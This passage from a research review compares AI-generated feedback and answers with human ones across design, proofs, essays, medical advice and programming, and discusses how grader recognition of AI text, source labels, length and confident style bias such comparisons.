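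DesignMentor's replies contained an average of 2.4 follow-up questions, compared with 0.7 for ordinary ChatGPT. Participants rated DesignMentor higher for critiquing the current design (4.24 against 3.64), for fitting their context (4.28 against 3.68) and, by the widest margin, for making them aware of their design decisions (4.16 against 2.92). They rated the two about equally on identifying next steps. The study did not measure whether the graphics improved.

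The experiment had no human expert, so it can't show how close DesignMentor comes to a professor. But it suggests that part of what the earlier practitioners liked was a way of holding a conversation, and that a chatbot can do much of this when instructed to.

Nearly all the participants who were still exploring or developing their graphic preferred DesignMentor, but 63.6% of those evaluating a more finished one preferred ordinary ChatGPT. One participant said explaining everything to a chatbot was a waste of time and would rather have had that kind of discussion with teammates. This is a small sign of a preference for people as such, since the participant objected to having the conversation with a machine.

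### Problems in interface mockups

Researchers can also count the faults that advisers find. In heuristic evaluation, a designer checks a screen against written guidelines, for example that similar elements should look alike. In *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check 12 mobile app screens this way. Twelve design experts each checked six of the screens, so every screen had six human evaluators.

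Together, the experts and GPT-4 found 100 distinct problems. Only the experts found 62 of them, only GPT-4 found 9, and both found the other 29. The team compared GPT-4 with an average single expert on precision, the share of an evaluator's reported problems that count as valid, and recall, the share of the 100 known problems that the evaluator found.

| | GPT-4 | Average expert |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.603 | 0.829 |
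| Recall | 0.380 | 0.336 |

GPT-4 therefore found slightly more problems than a single expert did, but raised more false alarms. With six experts per screen, the experts together found 91 problems, compared with GPT-4's 38. The comparison of precision is a little unfair to GPT-4, because its suggestions counted only if designers judged them helpful, whereas the experts' findings seem to have counted unless they fell outside the assigned guidelines.

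GPT-4 was good at finding small faults such as poor contrast, misaligned text and unclear labels. The experts noticed more problems that depended on what a screen was for, and one spotted a label of "$27,632" on a graph about sleep. As in the sessions with practitioners, the model had only a text description of each element's size, colour and position. It once reported that two photos overlapped when only their invisible frames did.

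The experts knew which findings were GPT-4's, because the researchers demonstrated the tool after the experts had finished their own checks. They were still fairly positive. Several called it more thorough than they had been, and one compared it to a good junior designer. So people don't always react badly to advice they know comes from a model. These designers may have been more receptive because they saw GPT-4 as a tool for catching details and could dismiss a bad suggestion with a click.

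Another 12 designers used GPT-4's suggestions to revise screens and then asked for more. They rated 47% of the initial suggestions helpful or very helpful, compared with 33% in later rounds. Some decline is natural, because a screen has fewer faults once the obvious ones are fixed. But GPT-4 kept making suggestions, and they also became less accurate. Duan and colleagues describe the designers' edits as improvements, but no independent graders compared the screens before and after.

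### Comments on mathematical proofs

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) avoided two of the complications in the sessions with professors. All the feedback on proofs was written, and the people who ranked it did not know who or what had produced it.

The team took 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a language model each reviewed every answer. For the model's review, two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini drafted comments, and a third copy picked the better draft. Thirteen other former teaching assistants from the course then ranked the comments, which were shown in random order. They could also rank the option of writing their own comment from scratch.

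The assistants sometimes left no comment, so the number of options varied. This table covers the 81 rankings in which all four options were available. The average ranks are calculated from the published counts, and lower is better.

| Option | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 28 | 23 | 2.46 |
| Graduate assistant | 25 | 17 | 2.35 |
| Undergraduate assistant | 15 | 24 | 2.69 |
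| Write from scratch | 13 | 17 | 2.51 |

The model ranked first most often, but it also ranked last almost as often as the undergraduate assistant. The graduate assistant had a slightly better average rank than the model. When only one of the two assistants had commented, that comment ranked first more often than the model's, by 13 to 10 for graduates and 44 to 33 for undergraduates.

The rankers liked the model's detailed comments on answers with serious mistakes, but found them too long when the answer was mostly right. When neither assistant had left a comment, the rankers preferred writing their own to using the model's by 60 to 52. An experienced teacher may decide that a correct proof needs no comment, but the model commented on correct proofs anyway.

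These results don't show a strong preference for human feedback. The students didn't take part in the ranking, so the results also don't show what they would have preferred or whether they would have written better proofs. A teaching assistant can judge whether a comment is correct and suitable, but may not notice that it would confuse a beginner.

### Feedback on student writing

Researchers have studied feedback on essays more, and some have tracked what students did next. In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students’ Writing*, Steiss and colleagues (2024) sampled 200 history essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Sixteen people who had taught writing had already commented on the essays after three hours of training, taking 20 to 25 minutes on each. GPT-3.5 then commented on the same essays, using a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds.

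Trained raters scored both sets of comments from 1 to 5. The human comments averaged 4.0 and ChatGPT's 3.6, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. People did better on accuracy, clear directions, supportive tone and choosing what the student should work on next. ChatGPT was slightly better at tying its comments to the criteria for a good history essay.

The raters were not told the source, but the researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT's tone often revealed it. Some human evaluators also wrote comments between the lines of the essay, which ChatGPT did not do. The raters' expectations could therefore have affected the 0.4-point gap.

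The comments also differed in substance. When one student got a historical fact wrong, the human evaluator corrected it, while ChatGPT seemed to confirm the mistake. ChatGPT also told a student to mention specific actions by civil rights groups, although the essay already described some. Human feedback had its clearest advantage with the strongest and weakest writers. The researchers dropped two essays that were so short that ChatGPT produced no feedback on them. Including them would have given ChatGPT two very low scores.

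Neither the raters nor the researchers checked whether students used the comments. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on academic writing that comes closer to this. Students in that research, who didn't know the source of each comment, rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments but less than 20% of their instructors'. This is better evidence than the professors' sessions that people can prefer human advice on its merits, because the students judged unlabeled feedback on their own work. They might still have recognized the AI by its style. The result also shows that students found the instructors' comments more acceptable, which isn't quite the same as more useful.

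### Whether the work got better

Feedback can also be tested by the quality of the next draft. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025), a meta-analysis, compared students' performance after feedback from AI and after feedback from teachers or classmates. According to its abstract, which appears in Claire Labs' *How does AI compare to human feedback?*, it covers 41 studies with 4,813 students.

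The pooled difference was 0.25 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That range includes a small advantage for people and a fairly large one for AI. Results also varied widely among the studies of language and writing (*I*² = 95%), so an average is of little help to a teacher choosing between feedback from AI and from people. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, likewise found no significant effect of ChatGPT feedback on writing.

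Lu and colleagues ran a randomised trial of combined human and AI feedback. In an introductory economics course, 354 students each wrote two essays, received comments from a teaching assistant and revised their drafts. For one essay, chosen at random, the assistant saw a language model's suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them. For the other, the assistant worked alone.

Students' revisions were 0.50 standard deviations better when the assistant had AI help, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. The difference was larger when the assistants adopted more of the model's suggestions. The assistants also said the suggestions helped them spot mistakes they had overlooked.

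But the students did no better on a test after the revision. The model wrote a suggestion for each item in the marking scheme, such as to explain that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. Such comments may lead a student to add a missing point without understanding it well enough to use it elsewhere. The assistants without AI help had the same marking scheme, so access to it cannot explain the better revisions, though the model may have applied it more thoroughly.

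Students who get feedback directly from a model may make less use of it. Hargis, in *AI vs Teacher Feedback*, describes an experiment by Farrokhnia and colleagues that randomly assigned 70 graduate students to comments from a teacher or from AI given one of two prompts. The students who got AI comments received more feedback but revised less. The paper, *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026), concludes that good feedback is not enough to improve an essay if students don't engage with it, and recommends that teachers help them interpret and apply it.

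The economics students may have taken the model's suggestions more seriously because a teaching assistant had chosen and forwarded them. Or the assistants may have removed the bad ones. To find out which, researchers could give two groups of students identical comments that an assistant has already checked, tell only one group that a model drafted them, and compare the revisions.

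## Whether graders recognise the source, and how much a label changes ratings

A grader who knows how chatbots write can still recognise an answer after "as an AI language model" is deleted, because the stock words, tidy structure and steady tone remain. The graders in the Hannover drug study saw no labels, but they identified ChatGPT's answers almost perfectly. The researchers found this out only because they asked the graders to guess the source.

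A grader's correct guess about the source affects the result only if it changes the rating. Researchers measure this effect by putting different labels on the same text and comparing the ratings.

### How often readers recognise AI text

Hulman, Dollerup and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT- versus human-generated answers to frequently asked questions about diabetes*, ran one of the first recognition tests, two months after ChatGPT's release. They showed 183 employees of a Danish diabetes centre ten questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human expert, and asked which was ChatGPT's. The team had removed some obvious clues, such as closing advice to consult a health professional, and edited the answers to similar lengths, averaging 56 words for ChatGPT and 52 for the experts.

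The employees were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 35 who had used ChatGPT before were right 67.4% of the time, and the others 57.6%. Employees who had worked with patients were right 61.2% of the time, and those who hadn't 57.3%, but that difference was not significant. Familiarity with ChatGPT's writing apparently helped more than knowledge of diabetes. The easiest answer to spot, which 74% identified correctly, used the word "libido", which is rare in Danish.

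Far more people have used a chatbot since then, and regular users can be very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by a language model given the same headlines. The four freelancers who did not write with language models flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. The five who often did flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones.

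Those five went on to judge 300 articles in total, including some by newer models and some that a model had paraphrased or "humanised" to hide the usual signs. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. They looked for words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. Individuals were less reliable than the group. One of the five took informal writing as a sign of a human author, and recognised only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of its humanised ones.

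Many professionals do much worse. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recognition studies from 2025 and 2026. In one, by Jain, experienced oral surgeons identified the source of full-length research manuscripts 54% of the time. In another, by Vaccaro and colleagues, readers from medical school admissions committees were right about 56% of personal statements. But in a study by Goodman and colleagues, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time.

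Only two of the 24 results for text in Ramos's review were clearly above chance. That count understates how well some people do, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each judged. Two readers who were almost never wrong therefore did not count as better than chance.

Knowledge of AI may not be enough to recognise the source either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 readers with a background in machine learning whether research abstracts came from a person, a language model, or a person whose text a model had edited. The readers were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% for random guessing. They called only 10 abstracts fully AI-generated, although 33 were. Scientific abstracts follow strict conventions, so they may leave less room for a recognisable style than magazine articles do.

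Recognition results also depend on how researchers define success. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests an AI system that writes reports on rare diseases, showed 32 clinicians five pairs of reports each, with one AI report and one published report in every pair. It reports that 26 of them did not consistently identify the source, meaning that they got at most three pairs right. If all 32 had guessed, an average of 26 would also have got at most three right, because the chance of guessing four or five correctly is 6/32. But with so few pairs, a clinician with a modest ability to tell the reports apart would often get at most three right too.

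News readers also seem to struggle to recognise the source. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* by Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) could not reliably distinguish articles written by people from those written by six language models. Their accuracy fell after about 30 articles, which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue. But participants made only 2,318 judgments, about two each, so this finding must come from the small minority who judged more than 30 articles.

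The prompt can make a model harder to recognise. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) asked participants to chat with a person and an AI system, then pick the person. With suitable prompts, three systems were each picked as the person at least half the time. Graders may therefore recognise a model more easily when it writes in its ordinary style than when it is told to sound human.

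The prose of current models still contains plenty of clues to its source, even if many people miss them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested language models as detectors in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and misjudged only one of 9,687 human texts in English. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model as a "blind" grader, because the model can recognise the source even when a human grader can't.

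### Unmarked AI answers in university exams

People who take part in a recognition test know that some of the texts are by AI. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested markers who did not know that a study was happening. In summer 2023 the team created 33 fake students at the University of Reading and entered 63 exam submissions by GPT-4 in five psychology modules, about 5% of the submissions in each module. Students took these exams at home and wrote either short answers or an essay. The team submitted GPT-4's text unchanged, apart from removing reference lists and adding minimal formatting.

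Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI submissions and mentioned AI in only two of them, so 94% went undetected. On average, the undetected submissions scored a little more than 5 percentage points higher than real students' work, or just over half a degree classification. Only 16% of the real submissions scored above the AI median for the same module.

GPT-4 got higher grades than students in four of the five modules. In the fifth, for final-year students, its grades were towards the bottom of the range. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was weaker at more abstract reasoning, but note that there were only three GPT-4 essays in that module.

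The 94% is not comparable with the accuracy of guesses, because markers could report suspected misconduct but nobody asked them to sort the submissions by source. A marker might have suspected an answer was AI-generated but decided the evidence was too weak to accuse a student. Markers knew about ChatGPT, and some had put exam questions into it to compare its answers with suspicious ones.

The human baseline is uncertain too, because real students could have used ChatGPT at home. If they did, the study partly compared AI answers with other AI answers. Still, the markers didn't know about the experiment, so they graded as they would in an ordinary exam and had no extra reason to look for AI.

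Even a brief warning may help people recognise a chatbot. Ramos reports an experiment by Kober and colleagues in which women chatted with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew in advance that they might be talking to a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. The experiment had only 21 participants, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

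### The Reddit answers with true and false labels

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused the r/AskDocs answers from Ayers and colleagues' study. They drew 65 of the 195 questions at random, leaving out those where an answer asked for more information. Each participant read one question with either the physician's or ChatGPT's answer, labelled as written by either a physician or a chatbot. The label was false for some participants, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

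The participants were members of the public, whom the team recruited online. They imagined that they had asked the question, then rated the answer from 1 to 5. The average empathy ratings were:

| | Label: chatbot | Label: physician | Effect of physician label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text | 3.30 | 3.65 | +0.35 |
| Physician's text | 2.33 | 2.58 | +0.25 |
| Effect of ChatGPT's text | +0.97 | +1.07 | |

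On average, ChatGPT's text raised empathy ratings by 1.02 points, more than three times the 0.30-point increase from a physician label. The label had a similar effect on both kinds of text (0.35 and 0.25 points), and the difference was not significant.

The same calculation for the other ratings gives similar results:

| Rating | Effect of ChatGPT's text | Effect of physician label |
|---|---|---|
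| Empathy | +1.02 | +0.30 |
| Quality of information | +0.91 | +0.19 |
| Would like a doctor to respond this way | +0.96 | +0.30 |
| Trust | +0.82 | +0.36 |
| How good the answer was | +0.99 | +0.28 |

The label mattered most for trust and least for quality. ChatGPT's text with a physician label had the highest average on every measure.

Judging by these figures, complete unblinding would reduce ChatGPT's lead in empathy by about 30%. The lead is 1.02 points when both texts carry the same label and 0.72 points (3.30 − 2.58) when both are labelled correctly.

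The four averages don't quite fit another result in the paper. ChatGPT averaged 3.30 for empathy with one label and 3.65 with the other, so its overall average should lie between those numbers. But in a separate comparison of the 65 pairs, ChatGPT averaged 3.25 and the physicians 2.60, a lead of only 0.65. The size of the text effect is therefore uncertain, although even 0.65 is about twice the label effect.

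Exclusions are another weakness. Of the 2,484 people recruited, the team kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, remembered the stated author and summarised the question accurately. Of those, 978 had seen a physician label and 476 had seen a chatbot label. The paper does not explain the imbalance. If people who saw a chatbot label failed the checks more often, those who remained may have differed from the physician-label group in ways that affected their ratings.

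To find out why ChatGPT's text did well, the researchers had 11 research assistants code the answers without telling them anything about AI. The assistants found more reassurance, validation of feelings and signs of active listening in ChatGPT's answers, and rated the physicians' answers as much more hurried.

### Other label experiments

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) had a total of 2,280 people in two experiments read the same four exchanges about topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. The answers were labelled as coming from a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a physician had edited them.

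In the first experiment, the physician label had small effects compared with the AI label, raising empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations and reliability ratings by 0.28. Using the same calculation as for the pooled empathy scores, a random person who saw the physician label would rate empathy higher than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

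People rated advice labelled as coming from both a physician and AI no higher than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow advice if they believed AI was involved. But they were about as likely to save a link to the supposed AI service (18.5%) as to the physicians' service (19.3%).

Most other label experiments also found higher ratings for text labelled as human. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated the quality of advice 3.91 when it had a human label and 3.60 when it had an AI label. This 0.31-point gap is close to the effects Ruben and colleagues found. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people found health advice more credible if it supposedly came from a nurse, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026),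 labels affected ratings of written comments even though the participants knew a lot about AI and used it often.

A label can also change whether raters prefer the person's text or the model's. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a book in which Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people chose which of the two better matched the intended style.

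| Labels | People chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

GPT-4 had a small lead without labels but lost it with true labels. Part of this effect may come from Queneau's name, because the labels named both the author and the model. Haverals and Martin also tested neutral labels, but only with AI judges. Labels affected the AI judges more than people, with a gap between true and swapped labels of 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7.

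Readers with relevant expertise can react to labels too. Akpinar and colleagues told about half their participants the true source of each abstract and had the rest guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human abstracts was 0.38 among those who guessed and 0.78 among those who were told. For AI-edited abstracts, it was 0.28 and 0.83. Trust in fully AI-generated abstracts was almost the same in both groups, at 0.51 and 0.54.

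The AI-generated abstracts therefore had the highest average trust when readers didn't know the source and the lowest when they did, even though disclosure didn't lower trust in them. With 69 participants, the exact order is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that readers who had to guess suspected AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract, so being told that a person had written one removed a doubt.

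### How recognition can bias a comparison

Unblinding can bias a comparison in either direction, depending on whether the graders distrust AI or like it. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), people who used AI every day rated both a human-written and an AI-written document higher than others did, and preferred the AI-written one. They may like AI, or they may just like the way it writes. In most label experiments, an AI label lowered ratings on average, but a panel of three or five experts may not share the average attitude.

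The size of the bias depends on how well the graders guess. Suppose they attribute a share *t* of the AI answers to AI, and also a share *f* of the human answers. If believing that AI wrote an answer lowers its rating by *b* points, the AI answers lose *b* × *t* on average and the human answers lose *b* × *f*. The AI's lead therefore changes by:

−*b* × (*t* − *f*)

If the guesses are no better than chance, *t* equals *f* and both sides lose the same amount. Taking *b* as 0.30, from Ruben and colleagues' empathy ratings, the recognition results above give these losses:

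| Graders | *t* | *f* | Loss for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers who did not write with language models | 57% | 52% | 0.01 |
| Diabetes centre staff who had not used ChatGPT | 58% | 42% | 0.05 |
| Diabetes centre staff who had used ChatGPT | 67% | 33% | 0.10 |
| Freelancers who often wrote with language models | 93% | 3% | 0.27 |
| Physicians in the Hannover study | about 100% | about 0% | 0.30 |

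This is only a rough guide, because a guess about the source may affect a rating less than an explicit label, and experts may react differently from the public. But it helps show which results are vulnerable to bias. ChatGPT's lead of 1.5 points for empathy in the original Reddit study is too large for a bias of 0.3 points to explain. In Hannover, the physicians' median for quality was three points higher than ChatGPT's, also far more than the typical label effect. The teachers' lead of 0.4 points over ChatGPT in the study of feedback on history essays is much less secure, since the raters could often tell which comments were ChatGPT's.

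### Why a correct guess doesn't prove bias

A grader may recognise an AI answer by how good or bad it is. Someone who reads that an insulin is a painkiller may conclude that no physician wrote the answer, and also give it a low score. The error causes both the correct guess and the low score. An unusually thorough answer can likewise reveal that a model wrote it and earn a high score on its merits.

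Cause and effect are just as hard to separate when graders guess the source wrongly. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 licensed Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists rate answers to six letters from newspaper readers. Each letter had one answer from the newspaper's own expert and one from GPT-4, which was instructed to imitate a psychologist's style. The team had removed bullet points and other signs of AI. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

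Their ratings followed their guesses much more closely than the real source:

| Rating | AI | Expert | Believed to be AI | Believed to be expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts, but the clinicians decided for themselves who wrote each answer and may have assumed that the better ones came from experts. The 1.7-point gap in emotional empathy ratings is more than five times the effect of the randomly assigned label in Ruben and colleagues' study. Unless clinicians are far more biased than the public, most of the gap probably arose because they attributed the answers they liked to experts.

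People can also associate quality with AI. In the study of requirements engineering (specifying what a piece of software should do), participants judged how complete each document was and whether a person or AI had written it. Of those who rated the AI document "fully complete", 57.1% correctly identified its source, compared with 43.9% of those who gave the human document the same rating. Some participants may have expected AI to write more thoroughly than people.

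### Remedies and their costs

Rewriting all the answers in a common style, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals, removes many clues to their source. The human answers need rewriting as well as the model's, because skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' study still recognised AI articles that had been paraphrased. If a model has rewritten both sets, signs of machine prose no longer distinguish them.

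When answers are rewritten to hide their source, graders no longer see the original work. If clear writing is part of what makes an answer good, rewriting removes a real difference. It may also improve one side more than the other or introduce errors, so someone has to check every text against its original. Rewriting also doesn't fully hide the source. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. A model grader could therefore recognise where the ideas came from, though human graders may not be able to.

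Researchers can instead ask the model to avoid its usual style or write to a set length. But users who don't give the same instructions may get different answers. Matching length can also mean editing human answers that are too long. Hulman and colleagues, for example, had two health professionals shorten some of the experts' published answers.

Graders have less reason to look for AI answers if they don't know that AI is involved. In a study of bar-exam answers, researchers copied the model's answers into answer booklets. At Reading, keeping AI submissions to about 5% helped make them inconspicuous, but a study without existing exams to draw on would need about 19 human answers for each AI answer to match that share.

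This approach also raises the question of consent, because the Reading markers did not agree to take part in advance. The university treated the project as a check on its exams that needed no formal research ethics submission, and the team explained it to the markers afterwards. Other institutions may not allow this. Secrecy is also becoming less effective, since graders may suspect AI even if nobody mentions it.

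Asking graders to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each answer takes little effort. Asking before the ratings, or after each one, would put the idea of AI in their heads while they rate the remaining answers. Waiting until the end avoids this, though graders may have forgotten some answers by then. Researchers should report how often graders attributed the AI answers to AI, and how often they attributed the human answers to AI. Graders' reasons are also useful because they can show whether a guess was based on style ("it used too many bullet points") or quality ("it recommended the wrong drug").

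Researchers can measure bias directly by randomly assigning true and false labels to some of the answers, as Ruben and colleagues did, and having the same kind of experts who do the blinded grading rate them. This requires more graders and some deception, but it lets researchers estimate *b* for their own panel instead of relying on an estimate from members of the public.

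## How length, style and unnoticed errors affect graders

A grader who doesn't know who wrote an answer may still prefer it because it is longer, neater or more confidently worded. These features often go with better content, so it is hard to tell whether the grader is rewarding them or the content.

### Length in the Reddit study

ChatGPT's answers to the r/AskDocs questions averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. To test the effect of length, Ayers and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the physicians' longer replies. Graders preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of all evaluations, but in 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median and 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. The physicians' longer replies also scored higher for quality and empathy than their replies overall, but still significantly lower than ChatGPT's answers.

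These groups overlap, which hides part of the pattern. If the overall figure is the average of two equal halves, the figure for the shorter half is 2 × 78.6 − 71.4, or 85.8%. The same method separates the third quarter from the longest quarter.

| Physicians' replies | Graders preferred ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Shorter half | about 86% |
| Third quarter | about 81% |
| Longest quarter | 62% |

Most of the fall therefore comes from the longest quarter of replies, which contains only about 49. The paper gives that group a confidence interval of 54.0% to 69.3%. If the three graders of each pair had always agreed, the interval would be about 48% to 76%, which includes an even split.

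ChatGPT's advantage shrinks in this analysis but doesn't disappear. Some of the remaining lead could still come from length, because the analysis doesn't make the lengths equal. A physician's reply of about 62 words was long enough to be in the longest quarter, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. Physicians' replies averaged 52 words, so the averages of their four quarters must add up to 208. The second and third quarters must each average at least 17, so the longest quarter can have averaged at most 174 words, and probably far fewer.

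The fall also doesn't prove that length caused the preference. A physician who writes more usually includes more, and may have chosen a question that interested them or that a chatbot handles badly. Two of the published examples show the difference between content and padding. When someone had splashed bleach in an eye, ChatGPT advised rinsing for at least 15 minutes and listed symptoms that needed urgent care, while the physician's short reply did neither. When someone had swallowed a toothpick, ChatGPT said twice that serious harm was highly unlikely. All three graders preferred ChatGPT's answer in both cases.

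Outside medicine, longer answers also contain more content. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey participants who let a language model answer for them, the models' answers to a question about drones had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for people's own answers. Newer models still write more than people do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human reviews of research papers average 155 words, while the averages for 12 models range from 194 to 516.

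### Controlling for length and style

One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, limited answers to 3,000 characters, but their lengths still varied widely. For each of 300 questions, the researchers therefore had people compare answers from the three models whose answers were closest in length.

Matching answers by length would hardly have worked on Reddit, because few of the physicians' replies were as long as even ChatGPT's shorter answers. A word limit would have kept all the questions but changed the task. A 60-word limit would have suited most of the physicians but shortened ChatGPT's average answer by more than two-thirds.

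Researchers can instead leave the answers as they are and adjust for these features with a regression, as Ahn and Kim did for visualization advice. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a regression to analyse 1,571 votes by 357 clinicians, who typed in their own medical questions and chose between answers from two unnamed models. The study included no human answers, so it shows what clinicians respond to in a text, not how models compare with people.

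The answers that clinicians preferred had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. To separate length from formatting, Wu and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each competitor from the results of many pairings. With one feature added, it is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* = *a* − *b* + *γd*

*P* is the chance that a clinician prefers model A's answer to model B's, and *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths. The answers differ by *d* standard deviations in some feature, such as length, and *γ* is that feature's weight. The full version has a *γd* term for each feature. The table shows *P* for two equally strong models when A's answer is one standard deviation higher on a single feature.

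| Feature | *γ* | Chance that A wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.63 | 65% | 57% to 73% |
| Length | 0.12 | 53% | 48% to 58% |
| Citations | 0.11 | 53% | 48% to 58% |
| Headers | 0.09 | 52% | 49% to 55% |
| Lists | −0.40 | 40% | 32% to 49% |

Only bold text and lists were significant in the regression by Wu and colleagues, who conclude that length adds little once other features are included. That is too strong, because the interval for length includes effects large enough to matter. *SciArena* (2025), a site where people vote on answers about scientific literature, found a weight of 0.14 for length. It cites a weight of 0.25, equivalent to a 56% chance of winning, for Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena. The results from Wu and colleagues don't rule out that clinicians like long answers as much as the general public does. Longer answers probably also contain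 more bold text, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

A regression can also overstate the effect of length. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a difference in length was associated with a 21.4% change in the win rate, while differences in content had no significant effect. Readers of research answers presumably care about content, so the measure of content probably missed much of what they cared about, and longer answers probably contained more of it.

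Length can distort measures of style. Longer texts repeat more words, so their share of different words is smaller. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), which compares models' answers with therapists', reduces this problem by dividing the number of different words by the square root of the total number of words.

### When the longer answer is better

Controlling for length means estimating which answer would win if both were equally long. This makes sense if the extra words are padding. But suppose one source typically lists five warning signs in 100 words and the other lists two in 40. If the longer answers keep winning, a regression may attribute the wins to length and rate the two sources as equal, although a patient would be safer with the longer answers.

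Omissions in medical answers can be dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests AI systems on cases that doctors refer to specialists for advice. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that the systems' recommendations in that study could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A strict word limit might well lead to more of these errors.

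Scoring completeness and padding separately is safer than giving a single score for length, which cannot show that an answer is both complete and padded. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, scored them separately for ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a forum for programmers. They judged 65% of the answers comprehensive, meaning that the answer covered every part of the question and gave a complete solution, and 77% to contain something redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary. Many answers must therefore have been both complete and padded.

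### Errors in fluent answers

Kabir and colleagues also found incorrect information in 52% of the answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The most common problem was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Its code errors were usually faulty logic or misused or invented functions. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer would flag at once.

Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with people's. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

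The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 against 3.21). But they failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's clear explanations and complete-looking solutions had persuaded them. They were most likely to miss errors that they could find only by running code or reading long documentation.

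When the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT had answered five of the test's eight questions incorrectly, so if the programmers had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 77% and 63% could be chance. Still, there is no sign that they liked its answers less when those answers were wrong.

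*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. People recruited online marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample to estimate the true error rate.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs marked wrong by crowdworkers | Outputs marked wrong by the authors | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the authors' |
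|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

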